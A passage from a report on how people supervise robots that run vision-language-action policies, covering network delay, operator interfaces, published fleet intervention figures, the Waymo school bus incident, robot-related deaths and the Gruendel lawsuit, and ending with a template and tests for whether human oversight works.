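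The two humanoid tasks come from *ExtremControl*, with ten trials at each delay, and the slot task comes from *Human-Robot Interface for Teleoperated Robotized Planetary Sample Collection and Assembly* (2024). An operator can make a move and then wait for the delayed picture if the object stays still, like a guidewire, but not if it keeps moving, like a ball. This approach therefore suits a stalled arm over a bin of bottles, but fails if the bottles are on a conveyor belt. Driving seems to fall in between. *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) reports that people steering a mobile robot first became significantly slower and less accurate at delays between 200 and 300 milliseconds.

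### Jitter and lost data

The guidewire experiment in *Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Robots* (Chen, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) also tested other network faults. Eight clinicians and eight engineering students made 480 attempts under 15 network conditions. Jitter, or variation in the delay, had no clear effect on completion time or errors, even at 80 milliseconds. When 5% of the data packets were lost, average errors per attempt, such as entering the wrong artery, rose from 0.56 to 1.19, and successful attempts fell from 30 to 28 out of 32. All eight clinicians rated this condition unacceptable.

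The worst results came from a simulated satellite link that combined long delay, jitter, packet loss and low bandwidth. Only 25 of 32 attempts succeeded, with an average of 1.91 errors. At an even lower bandwidth, the video froze and nobody could finish the task, so the researchers dropped that condition before the main experiment. Warehouse staff who check only the average network delay could miss all of these problems.

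### What a faster network doesn't fix

An operator watching a screen can't feel the gripper touch something. When the arm follows position commands stiffly, it may push hard against an object that the operator thinks it has barely reached. In Maniformer's door-opening test, the peak force was 120.5 newtons under stiff control and 34.6 newtons when the arm could yield to contact. Yielding also raised the success rate from 83% to 100%.

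Giving the operator a sense of touch helps with some tasks. In *Sensory Manipulation as a Countermeasure to Robot Teleoperation Delays* (2023), 41 students moved a virtual cube despite a visual delay. With simulated touch, they placed it about as accurately as they did without the delay, but more slowly. Fine assembly remains difficult. In *DexTeleop-0* (2026), novices using a force-aware control system picked up a peg in every attempt but inserted it in only 52% of attempts. The insertion rate was 64% with a simpler force-tracking method.

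Operators can find it hard to judge depth when they watch a robot from outside. Fang and colleagues asked people to make a humanoid robot walk to a wall and flip a light switch. Participants succeeded in only 8% of attempts with an outside view, and in every attempt with a stereo view from the robot itself. However, objects and even the robot's hands can disappear from a narrow first-person view.

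VR headsets provide depth and a natural way to look around, but people can't wear them for long. Maniformer reports that people used a headset for an average of 19 minutes before feeling discomfort, compared with 62 minutes for an ordinary screen. The headset average excludes two sessions that ended after three and eight minutes. Including them would lower it to about 16 minutes, a small part of an eight-hour shift.

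A humanoid can be harder to control than its human-like arms and legs suggest. Maniformer compared computer models of 25 two-armed robots. In a vertical slice through the shoulder, humanoid arms could point a tool in an average of 41% of the tested directions, compared with 75% for arms mounted on a table. An operator may therefore comfortably reach a position that the robot can't copy.

The operator also has to control the robot's head, waist and base. Picking an item off the floor and placing it on a table behind the robot took 35.7 seconds when the operator controlled everything with one pair of handheld controllers, and 16.7 seconds when the operator steered the head and base with a headset and software moved the waist. With headset steering, looking around can move the robot. Fang and colleagues avoided this by letting the operator look around within a wide camera image without sending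 the robot any command.

### Steering the robot or approving its plan

Steering is slow and tiring, so it may be better for the operator to give advice instead. *Experimental Assessment of Human-Robot Teaming for Multi-Step Remote Manipulation with Expert Operators* (Pérez-D'Arpino, Khurshid and Shah, 2020) tested this at MIT with a two-armed robot and 12 experts. Six had experience with bomb-disposal robots, and the other six had operated MIT's robots in a disaster-response competition.

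Each expert completed three tasks twice with each of four interfaces, making 288 runs. The tasks were putting a cylinder in a container, pulling a cylinder out of a box with one hand while holding the box with the other, and opening a cabinet to press a button inside.

- In the first interface, the operator moved a small copy of the robot's arms while watching four camera views.
- The second added a live three-dimensional view to the first.
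- In the third, the operator dragged virtual hands to a target position on a screen, and the robot worked out how to get there.
- In the fourth, the robot proposed each movement as an animation. The operator could approve it, or reject it and position the hands themselves.

Approving the robot's proposals took about as long as steering it directly, with fewer unintended collisions and a lower workload. Dragging the virtual hands was the slowest method, especially for the bomb-disposal group, though the two groups were about equally fast when approving proposals. The three-dimensional view gave operators more information, but it made direct steering slower without significantly improving accuracy, perhaps because they had to adjust the view while their hands were busy.

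The robot in this study had learned a model of each task in advance, so its proposals were usually worth approving, but a VLA that has just failed may make poor ones. Timing started when the operator took control of the interface, so the times don't include how long an operator would take to respond to an alarm.

In *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) reduced the operator's input further. Sixteen people in VR chose a rock by looking at it and pressing a button, and the robot picked it up. They chose where to put it in the same way. This took 18.4 seconds per rock, compared with 47.7 by joystick, but the joystick was more accurate when the rock had to go in a precise spot. The simulator gave the robot the exact position of each rock, which a warehouse camera can't do.

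Delay also adds less time when the operator advises the robot than when they steer it. A 300-millisecond round trip adds about 18 seconds to the task if steering takes as many corrections as in the two-centimetre test, but only 0.3 seconds if the operator gives advice with a single click.

Which method works depends on the fault:

| Fault | Advice or approval | Direct control |
|---|---|---|
| The arm is about to pick the wrong bottle | Point to the right one | Works, but more slowly |
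| The gripper keeps missing | Choose another place to grip | Works if the operator can judge depth |
| A bottle is wedged under another | Works only if the policy can free it | Often works, but the operator may need touch |
| The policy can't do a new task | Doesn't help | Works if the robot is physically able |
| The camera is blocked | Doesn't help unless another view is available | The same, so someone on site may have to clear it |
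| The arm is moving fast towards a hand | Too late | Too late |

Advice given in words is especially uncertain to work. The VLAs that Darwish and colleagues tested failed at every new instruction, so telling a robot to "free the bottle at the back" may achieve nothing. Pointing to an object avoids some of the ambiguity, but the policy still has to act on that input.

A compromise is to combine the operator's movements with the VLA's. The software in *SAPS* (2026) does this at every control step, 20 times a second in simulation. Blending works well for correcting a grasp that is slightly off. It is riskier when the operator and the VLA choose different routes. If one steers left around a shelf post and the other steers right, averaging their movements would send the robot into the post.

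### Two operators working together

Some jobs need one person to steer and another to provide a different view. *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems* (Kenan, García Cárdenas and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight pairs of people in a simulated nuclear plant. In each pair, one person controlled a drone with a radiation sensor and the other controlled a ground robot with an arm. Each pair had to find and shut off a radiation source, then bring a rescue dummy to safety.

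| Arrangement | Mission time | Collisions per trial | Correct answers about the situation | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same room, shared display | 292.8 s | 0.9 | 91.1% | 38.2 |
| Separate locations, shared display | 351.6 s | 3.0 | 80.0% | 57.7 |
| Same room, separate displays | 385.1 s | 3.3 | 69.3% | 42.0 |

Being in the same room reduced workload, while sharing a display mainly helped each person know what the other was doing. Pairs who had both spoke 158 words per trial, compared with 250 for pairs in separate locations and 299 for pairs with separate displays.

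A remote warehouse operator and the packer beside the robot are in separate locations. Showing the packer the operator's view might help them coordinate, for example by keeping the packer from reaching into the bin as the arm starts to move. This is an extrapolation, because nobody in this experiment stood near a robot. The participants also weren't experts, and a single click replaced the difficult work of grasping the dummy.

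### Corrections as training data

When an operator rescues a robot, the recording can help train the robot's policy. A policy trained only on good demonstrations may be unable to recover from a mistake. HG-DAgger (human-gated dataset aggregation) is a method for training it to recover. A person watches the robot run its policy, takes over when they judge that it needs help, and steers it until it is back on track. The software adds the person's movements to the training data and retrains the policy, and the process repeats. The method is called "human-gated" because the person decides when to take over.

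Recent systems keep this cycle but divide the work differently. *HELP* has one person trigger the takeover and another steer. *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning* uses a synchronised leader arm to make switching easier, and compares the policy's output with the person's movements to find situations unlike those in the training data. In the 96-robot trial, people corrected the robots before the robots practised on their own.

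In all of these, a correction is a stretch of movement that a person controlled. Pressing the stop button doesn't count, because it gives the policy no movement to copy. Taking over from an arm that keeps missing a bottle and taking over from one about to hit someone both count equally as corrections. A correction may also set the task back, as some takeovers did in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study.

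Researchers usually judge these methods by how often the robot succeeds after retraining. Suppose a robot knocks over a jar in ten of 100 attempts. Each time, the operator notices after the jar has fallen, stands it up and demonstrates a safer approach. After retraining, the robot knocks over only two jars in 100 attempts. The success rate has risen from 90% to 98% and the robot is safer, but the operator didn't prevent any of the 12 falls.

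A late correction can improve a policy as much as an early one, so better task success is very weak evidence that the person could intervene in time. To measure this, researchers would have to record when each hazard began, when the person took over, and whether the harm had already happened. They would also need to count the hazards that nobody noticed, which leave no correction in the data.

### If the connection drops

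If the connection drops while someone is steering, the robot must stop by itself, keep hold of its load and wait in a safe state. The Machinery Regulation requires the stop, but lets the manufacturer decide how long the robot may go without a signal before stopping. In their laboratory, Zhang and colleagues treated a command as out of date after 500 milliseconds.

The robot's behaviour during those 500 milliseconds depends on the kind of command. If the operator sends positions, as in that experiment, the arm goes to the last one it received and stays there. If the operator sends speeds, as with many joysticks, a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second travels another 25 centimetres before it starts to brake.

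Holding the last position can also be dangerous. If the arm was pressing on a door when the link failed, a stiff controller will keep pressing, perhaps with the 120 newtons in the door test. The robot should therefore limit its force and ease off when it loses contact with the operator. A walking robot should sit or kneel if it has room. The emergency stop beside any robot has to work without the network.

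Some robots continue the task on their own when the connection is poor or lost. In *Prompt2Auto* (2025), the robot completes the skill by itself if it detects a disconnection or excessive delay. Zhang and colleagues had a VLA take over from the operator when the network deteriorated. In ten supervised trials on a real arm, this combination succeeded nine times, compared with five for the VLA alone. However, its successful attempts took 63.7 seconds on average, while an operator who steered throughout took 28.3.

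When the link fails while an operator is controlling the robot, returning control to the VLA is reasonable if it was working well, but operators often take over because it wasn't. For example, if the operator stepped in because the VLA was pushing a jar off a shelf, the VLA could go on to knock the jar off. The robot should continue alone only through steps that someone has approved in advance, such as finishing a lift.

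When the connection returns, the robot should discard any commands that arrived late, or it might carry out half a second of old movements in a burst. The usual restart rules then apply, and the operator's controls have to match the robot's posture again.

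## Records from working fleets, accidents and lawsuits

Companies that run robots for paying customers generally know how often a person has to step in, because each intervention costs them money, but they seldom publish the number. *Habilis-β* (2026), which introduces a VLA for long-running work, proposes a measure that would make fleets easier to compare: mean time between interventions, or the hours a robot runs divided by the number of times a person steps in. A robot that needs help four times in an eight-hour shift has a mean time of two hours. To judge how well people supervise a fleet, an outsider would also need to know how many robots each person looks after and whether barriers keep workers away from them. None of the company accounts described here includes all three pieces of information.

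### Figure's humanoids at BMW

Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes an 11-month deployment of Figure 02, a humanoid robot, at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The robot took sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and placed them on a welding fixture with a tolerance of five millimetres. It ran for more than 1,250 hours, in ten-hour shifts, and loaded more than 90,000 parts. Figure AI doesn't say how much of this work a VLA controlled.

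The company counted an intervention whenever a person had to pause or reset the robot. It aimed for zero per shift but doesn't say how many there were. It also aimed to load all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles. At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts make 30,000 cycles, or about 240 in a ten-hour shift. A robot that only just met the accuracy target would therefore get two or three cycles wrong per shift. If a worker straightened a part without pausing or resetting the robot, the shift could still count as free of interventions.

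Figure had fewer robots working at BMW than its publicity suggested. In February 2025 its chief executive, Brett Adcock, wrote that a "fleet of robots" was performing "end-to-end operations" for BMW. A BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that only one robot worked at a time, and that it was then practising outside production hours. Assembly Magazine (2025) later put the total at two. The published total of 1,250 hours is consistent with one robot working at a time, since it equals 125 ten-hour shifts, or 25 working weeks. Even if nobody was hurt in that time, the record would support 95% confidence only that the injury rate is below about one per 420 hours.

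The spokesperson said the welding fixture stood inside a contained work cell. That leaves open whether people could walk up to the robot while it was fetching parts. BMW announced a second project in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, by Torka. The newer Figure 03 will sort parts into trolleys in the plant's logistics area, and it has soft components intended to make it safer. The announcement doesn't mention barriers, supervisors or the number of robots.

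In May 2026 Figure also streamed live video of its robots sorting packages. TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo* quotes Adcock as claiming that they had run for more than 24 hours "without failure", by which time they had sorted over 28,000 packages. The robots were working at Figure's own headquarters (humanoid.guide, *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*), not for a customer. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, reviewed an earlier one-hour demonstration of similar work, for which Figure claimed 95% accuracy. At that accuracy, the robots would have made about 1,400 mistakes in sorting 28,000 packages. Either they had become much more accurate, or by "failure" Adcock meant a breakdown rather than a misplaced package.

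### Robots that pick and pack orders

Ultra, a company that packs online orders in its customers' warehouses, uses VLAs from Physical Intelligence. In an account that Physical Intelligence (2026) published, Ultra reports a full shift at "96.4% autonomy", with a remote team stepping in when the model had trouble. If the figure is a share of time, a person was helping for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Those minutes could be two long interventions or a hundred ten-second corrections, one about every five minutes. By the fan-out formula, one person could oversee about 28 such robots, but Ultra doesn't publish its actual ratio. The figure also comes from a single shift that the company chose to show.

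Brightpick, another maker of warehouse robots, uses a VLA only as a backup. According to Brightpick's *How Reliable Is Robotic Picking in Real Warehouse Operations?*, a different model tries each pick first. If it fails, a VLA on the warehouse's own server tries, and if that fails too, the robot hands the job to a person, who may guide it remotely. The company says the two models together succeed in more than 99.7% of picks. At 200 picks an hour and a 0.3% failure rate, each robot would need help every 100 minutes on average, and a fleet of 20 would need it 12 times an hour. The combined success rate doesn't measure how well the VLA works alone. If the first model succeeded in 99% of picks, the VLA would need to complete only 70% of the rest to bring the total to 99.7%.

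Nomagic's claim that its VLA roughly halved the interventions its robots caused has a similar problem, because the company gives no starting rate. The same halving could leave a robot that needs help five times an hour or one that needs it once a day. *Nomagic’s new AI lab headed by former Google DeepMind researcher claims success* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the customer is Brack.Alltron, a large Swiss online retailer, and that older, conventional software around the VLA catches its errors and enforces safety. Nomagic admits that the VLA doesn't reach 99.9% success on its own. Brack.Alltron's owner says the robots now run "autonomous shifts through nights and Sundays", but doesn't say who responds if one stalls during those shifts.

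Nomagic's chief scientist told Kahn that needing a person even once an hour often makes automation uneconomic. For a robot making 200 picks an hour, one call for help an hour means a success rate of 99.5%. Companies therefore have a strong commercial reason to reduce calls for help, but much less reason to look for wrong picks that never lead to a call.

| Deployment | Amount of work published | Human help | Robots per person | Separation from workers |
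|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02 at BMW | 1,250 hours, 90,000 parts | Goal of zero per shift, result not given | Not given | Fixture in a contained cell, otherwise unclear |
| Ultra | One full shift | 3.6% of the shift, if measured by time | Not given | Not given |
| Brightpick | Not given | Under 0.3% of picks | Not given | Not given |
| Nomagic at Brack.Alltron | Not given | Roughly halved, rate not given | Not given | Not given |
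| Amazon's Vulcan | Not given | In rare cases, rate not given | Not given | Works in a zone without people |

The last row, included for comparison, comes from Rivière and Denain, who describe Vulcan as an arm that stows and picks items at close to human speed. Vulcan may not run a VLA. Like the Digit robots that Agility kept behind barriers, it works where a slow supervisor costs money but is unlikely to get anyone seriously injured. A good record there doesn't show that a packer could safely stand beside the same robot.

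### Remote assistance for driverless cars

Driverless cars are much better documented publicly, partly because they use public roads and several government bodies investigate them. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 vehicles.

Copying this ratio for robots would be a mistake. Waymo's agents answer questions that a car's software sends in unclear situations, rather than continuously monitoring the cars, and the software determines whether to follow the answers. The 3,000 vehicles also won't all be driving at once, and the 70 agents include a team that deals with emergency services and the aftermath of collisions.

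The staffing limits how much help the cars can get. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week. Waymo provides over 400,000 rides a week, so the agents have at most about 1.8 minutes per ride, even if they are never idle. How often they help is much harder to work out, because it depends on how long each request takes and how much of the time the agents are busy. If a request takes 20 seconds and agents are busy 70% of the time, there are almost four requests per ride. If a request takes three minutes and agents are busy 30% of the time, there is one for every five or six rides.

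In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox to ask how often people intervene. All seven companies refused to disclose this, according to his office's March report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. They disclosed more about the delay between car and agent.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
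| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 ms | Not stated |
| Waymo, staff abroad | 250 ms | Not stated |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not stated |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to agent, 80 ms back | Not stated |
| Zoox | Not stated | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

These are one-way figures, so a question and its answer together take about 300 milliseconds to cross the network when the Waymo agent is in the US, and about 500 when the agent is abroad. Markey's office considers the longer delays a serious danger, citing research in which a delay of 300 milliseconds could make remote driving dangerous. But when a car has stopped to ask a question, the extra 200 milliseconds matter far less than the seconds an agent needs to look at the scene. The report doesn't give agents' response times.

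Delay matters more when a person is steering remotely. Tesla told the senator that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. At that speed, a car travels 1.3 metres during a 300-millisecond delay. Tesla is one of the two companies that did not disclose their delay.

Several companies said that a car that can't reach its agent in time will put itself in a low-risk state, typically by pulling over. This is equivalent to a robot's safe state. A slow or broken connection should therefore delay the car without making it less safe, but only if the car can find somewhere to stop without advice.

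### The school bus in Austin

The best-documented case of wrong remote advice involved a Waymo car that had correctly stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas. Just before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, the bus stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The Waymo, which had nobody in it, was coming the other way and was the first vehicle to stop. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructs what happened next in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

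A Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, which is illegal in Texas. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus, four of them before the Waymo moved.

This account is preliminary. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists the case as ongoing, and the agency hasn't yet explained why the agent said no. Markey's office asks whether the agent lacked a US driving licence or was looking at old images because of a slow connection. This agent was in Michigan, so distance and foreign driving rules look like poor explanations, although half of Waymo's agents work abroad, where the company requires a local licence instead of an American one. The agent may have had a bad view, answered in a hurry, or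 thought the signals were inactive because other cars were going past.

Every company told the senator that its cars would ignore dangerous advice, and Waymo says its system can reject a suggestion. A car can check advice against what it detects reliably, such as a wall in its path. But it requests help with questions it can't resolve, so this protection is weakest on those questions. The car that requested help with whether the signals were active had little basis for overruling the answer.

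A warehouse robot could fail in the same way. Suppose an arm pauses because something in the bin might be a hand, and prompts a remote operator to check whether the bin is clear. The operator glances at one camera view, sees a glove-coloured bag and answers yes. If the arm then moves, the operator has removed the protection that the pause provided. It would be safer to let remote operators choose which bottle to pick but never let them cancel a protective stop.

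The case also shows how one fault can affect a whole fleet. Austin's school district had reported that several Waymo cars had passed stopped buses since the school year began. In December 2025 Waymo told the US road safety regulator that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software, about as many as it had in its fleet two months later. The January incident happened a month after that notice, and another followed two days later. The update evidently hadn't ended the problem, and the person who was the remaining safeguard in the January incident gave the wrong answer.

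### Why a packer can't rely on the same arrangement

Waymo can limit its remote agents to answering questions because its cars handle urgent situations themselves. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a nine-year-old crossing the road. NTSB reports that the car was travelling at 17 miles per hour and braked before the impact. The child had minor injuries. A remote agent then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. At 17 miles per hour, a car travels more than a metre in the 150 milliseconds it takes a signal to reach an agent, so the agent could hardly have helped sooner.

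A packer beside an arm has even less margin. In the earlier example, the gripper reaches a person's hand in 0.4 seconds. A round trip to a Waymo-style control room in the same country takes 0.3 seconds, which leaves 0.1 seconds for the operator to react and the arm to brake. Every average reaction time in the stopping experiments was longer than that.

Contact is another difference. A car, like a wheeled warehouse robot, can stay safe by touching nothing, but a robot that packs boxes can't.

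The arrangement also requires the machine to detect its own uncertainty. The Waymo car detected that it needed an answer about the bus, but many VLA failures show no outward sign of uncertainty. In the tests described earlier, policies carried out familiar tasks instead of the ones they had been given, and nothing in that kind of failure would trigger a request for help. The comparison with driverless cars holds for a stalled arm in a closed cell, but not for a robot that fails without stalling or works within reach of people.

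### Where people were when robots killed them

Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, ran a keyword search on the federal census of fatal work injuries and found only 41 deaths in 26 years. About 83% involved stationary robots. In 78%, the robot struck the worker while moving under its own power, and many of those deaths happened during maintenance. This pattern fits the older Swedish figures, in which most of the injured had been adjusting, repairing or programming the machine.

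In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) identified 77 robot-related accidents among the severe injuries that employers reported to OSHA between 2015 and 2022. The 54 accidents with stationary robots mostly caused finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso, while the 23 with mobile robots mostly caused leg and foot fractures.

Investigations of individual accidents show why a stop button so often made no difference. *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots*, published in 1984 by the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the federal research body for workplace safety, describes the death of a 34-year-old worker with 15 years' experience in die casting. Three weeks earlier, he had finished a one-week robotics course that taught him not to enter the working area of a running robot. He went in, apparently to clear scrap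 metal from the floor, and the back of the robot pinned him against a steel safety pole. A pinned worker may be unable to reach even a nearby button, and colleagues can press one only if they see what is happening.

Regina Elsea, 20, died in 2016 at Ajin USA, a car-parts factory in Alabama. According to OSHA, the line had stopped, and she and three colleagues went into a robot station to clear a sensor fault. The robot restarted and crushed her. The company later pleaded guilty to wilfully breaking the rule on isolating a machine's power before anyone works on it. Because the robot had already stopped when the danger began, the workers needed a way to be sure it would stay stopped, rather than someone to notice a fault and stop it.

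A death in South Korea is closer to the kind of work VLAs do. *Man crushed to death by robot in South Korea* (BBC News, 2023) relays local reports that a robot handling boxes of vegetables grabbed a robotics company employee who was inspecting it and pushed him against a conveyor belt. The robot had apparently failed to distinguish him from a box. This is an early press account, not a full investigation, but the victim was again a technician close to the machine who was doing something other than routine production.

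These cases make the missing intervention rates more important. Each time a worker enters a cell to free a stuck arm, they are in the kind of space where many of the victims died. A robot that needs five visits per shift exposes people five times as often as one that needs one, even if both have perfect stop buttons. If Nomagic's VLA did halve the visits, it may have made the site safer even if the robot moves no more carefully. Remote help also reduces this exposure, because the operator is away from the arm.

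Layne's data end in 2017, six years before Google announced RT-2, so the robots in them didn't run VLAs. Technicians have even more reason to isolate the power before entering the work area of a robot that runs a VLA, because they can't look up what the robot will do when it restarts.

### Gruendel v. Figure AI

Much of what the public has heard about safety inside a humanoid robot company comes from a dismissed employee. Robert Gruendel, Figure AI's former head of product safety, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks*, 2025). Gruendel says Figure fired him for raising safety concerns. A Figure spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed him for "poor performance" and called his claims "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court". No ruling or settlement appears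 to have been publicly reported by December 2026, so what follows is one side's account.

Gruendel alleges that when he joined in 2024, Figure had no formal safety procedures, no system for reporting incidents and no process for assessing the robots' risks. Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* quotes his description of a malfunctioning robot that punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a quarter-inch gash in the steel door. He also says that impact tests in July 2025 measured forces twenty times the pain threshold and, by his calculation, more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull.

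The allegations about the emergency stop bear most directly on supervision. Gruendel says he pressed for an emergency stop to protect employees who had to work near the robots, and that the company cooperated at first but then largely abandoned the effort. DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's summary of the complaint, says he had recommended maintaining a certified emergency stop, and that he gave detailed written warnings, including about the end of safety certification work, a few days before his dismissal. Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, a blog post about the case, adds Gruendel's claim that employees stood close to robots without the required barriers, training or reliable stop controls.

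Certification would give outsiders some evidence of how often the stop button fails. If Gruendel is right, people beside these robots lacked what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, and staying alert could not have made up for that.

Even a certified stop button would have given little protection against the punch. A fist moving at three metres per second reaches a person half a metre away in 0.17 seconds, and the quickest average response in the overrun experiments was about 0.25 seconds. Gruendel seems to have recognised this, since he also says he urged the chief engineer to move staff away from the robots.

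California law partly favours him because, as DDG explains, it presumes retaliation when an employer dismisses someone within 90 days of a protected complaint about working conditions, though the employer can rebut this. Figure could therefore lose because it can't justify the dismissal, without the court deciding how dangerous the robots were, and it could win on the dismissal even if they were dangerous. Test data and maintenance records disclosed during the case may be more informative about safety than the verdict.

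### Interventions that leave no trace

Accident records include the failures of supervision but almost none of its successes. Suppose robots in one warehouse make ten dangerous movements in a year, and workers stop nine of them in time. Robots in a second warehouse make one dangerous movement, and nobody reacts. Both warehouses report one injury, even though workers stopped 90% of the dangerous movements in the first and none in the second.

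US law doesn't fill this gap, because employers must report deaths, hospital admissions, amputations and losses of an eye to OSHA, but not near misses or timely presses of a stop button. If Gruendel's account is accurate, the punch that hit the refrigerator was a near miss that entered the public record only because the company and its safety chief fell out.

Company figures have the opposite fault, because they count interventions of every kind together. If a site's interventions fell from 100 to 50 a month, the total would not show whether the drop came entirely from fewer jams or partly from people no longer noticing dangerous movements.

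Outside evidence can correct a company's account, but it doesn't always exist. Fortune learned from BMW's spokesperson that only one robot worked at a time, but he wouldn't say whether the plant had one robot or several taking turns. In Austin, the school bus had cameras on its stop arms, and a federal agency obtained the question the car had sent and the reply. If a remote operator tells a warehouse robot that a bin is clear and the robot misses someone's fingers by a centimetre, the company that runs the robot probably has the only recording.

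## How to specify oversight and test whether it works

A company can test whether its supervisors would catch a fault by causing faults on purpose, under safe conditions, and counting how many they catch in time. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares this kind of test with a checklist. An auditor with a checklist can confirm that the robot has a stop button and a trained supervisor, but not that the supervisor would press the button. A test with real supervisors can show whether they would, but it costs more and needs staff who know how to run experiments.

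Langer and colleagues suggest combining a checklist with testing, for example by testing where the checklist gives no clear answer. They also warn that without concrete standards, a company can defend almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best possible one. To prevent this, a site should write down what would count as failure before it runs the test.

### The requirement form

"A trained operator must supervise the robots at all times" is a poor requirement, because it doesn't say what the operator has to achieve. A testable requirement has to state:

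- the hazard, and the event that starts it
- the time from that event until harm
- who or what must act
- the information they need
- the authority they need
- the safe state
- the workload under which they must still succeed
- the required probability of success, and the confidence level a test must reach

*Keeping an Eye on AI* provides a template that already covers several of these points, including the signals that reach the overseer and the power to halt the system. The paper applies it to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, the template revealed that two people shared oversight, so each might leave it to the other. The template has room for measurable results but doesn't set the time limit or the success rate that a test needs.

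A site should set the required probability by how many harms it can accept. Suppose twelve arms together make 2,400 picks an hour and put the wrong item in a tote once in 2,000 picks. That is about ten wrong items in an eight-hour shift. If packers catch 95% of them, about one wrong item leaves the site every two shifts. A site that ships only shampoo could accept that, but one that also ships drain cleaner may need a barcode reader to catch more of the errors.

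### A cell with twelve arms

The form below covers three hazards in a warehouse cell where twelve VLA arms fill totes, four packers close and label them, and one remote helper deals with stalls. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Person enters the arm's path | Wrong item in a tote | Stalled arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting event | Someone crosses a sensor line 1.3 m from the arm | The gripper releases the wrong item | The arm stops making progress |
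| Time to harm | 0.5 s | At least 60 s, when the tote leaves | 5 min, when totes back up and someone may go in to free the arm |
| Who or what must act | Safety controller | Packer | Remote helper |
| Information | Sensor signal | The order and a clear view into the tote | Live video that shows its own delay, the task and the last few attempts |
| Authority | Stops the arm whatever the policy commands | Holds a tote or pauses an arm without asking | Picks a new grip or steers the arm, but can't cancel a protective stop |
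| Safe state | Arm stopped, load held | Tote held, arm paused | Arm still, new work sent elsewhere |
| Workload | All twelve arms at once | Three arms, one tote a minute | Twelve arms, 24 calls an hour |
| Required success | Performance level d, and 99% of stops within 0.5 s | 95% caught before the tote leaves | 90% solved within 5 min |
| Confidence | 95% for the stopping times | 95% | 95% |

In the earlier separation example, the person and the arm close the gap between them in half a second, which is the time used in the first column. That column includes no packer or remote helper because nobody could reliably act in time.

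Filling in the workload can show that a job is impossible before anyone runs a test. A single packer for all twelve arms would have 1.5 seconds to check each item. With four packers, each would have six seconds per item, or a minute per ten-item tote, and would also have to close and label the tote in that time.

For stalls, the queueing model from earlier gives the share of calls that the helper has not finished after t minutes:

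share unfinished = e^(−(s − a) × t)

The helper can handle s = 1 call a minute and receives a = 0.4 calls a minute, so 5% of calls remain unfinished after five minutes. One helper should therefore meet the 90% requirement, as long as the arms fail independently.

### Timing the stop

To time the automatic stop, an engineer pushes a test object across the sensor line and measures how long the arm takes to come to rest. The engineer should use an external camera or motion sensor, because the robot's own log may leave out part of the delay. Nobody should walk towards a moving arm for this test.

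The stops should be tested under the worst conditions the cell allows, with each arm carrying its heaviest permitted load at full stretch and top speed while the other eleven are working and the network is busy. The engineer then repeats some stops with the policy's computer frozen and others with the network cable unplugged. Neither should change the result. If an arm stops more slowly, its stop depends on the computer or the network, and it should work without either.

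If all 300 stops, 25 on each of the twelve arms, take less than half a second and the load stays in the gripper, the site has met its timing requirement. It should still record the slowest stop, because a stop of 0.49 seconds leaves little margin for brake wear.

### Seeding faults

A seeded fault is a fault that testers introduce on purpose, under safe conditions, to see whether the supervisor catches it. Airports have long used a version of this called threat image projection. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, and the screener has to press a button to report it. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, describes an airport where 2.9% of bags got such an image.

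In the packing cell, testers could plant a wrong item by changing the arm's instruction. For example, the order lists shampoo, but the software tells the arm to pick a test bottle, which is sealed, filled with water and labeled as drain cleaner. The arm then packs the wrong bottle as smoothly as it would in a real mistake. A barcode reader further down the line catches any test bottle the packer misses.

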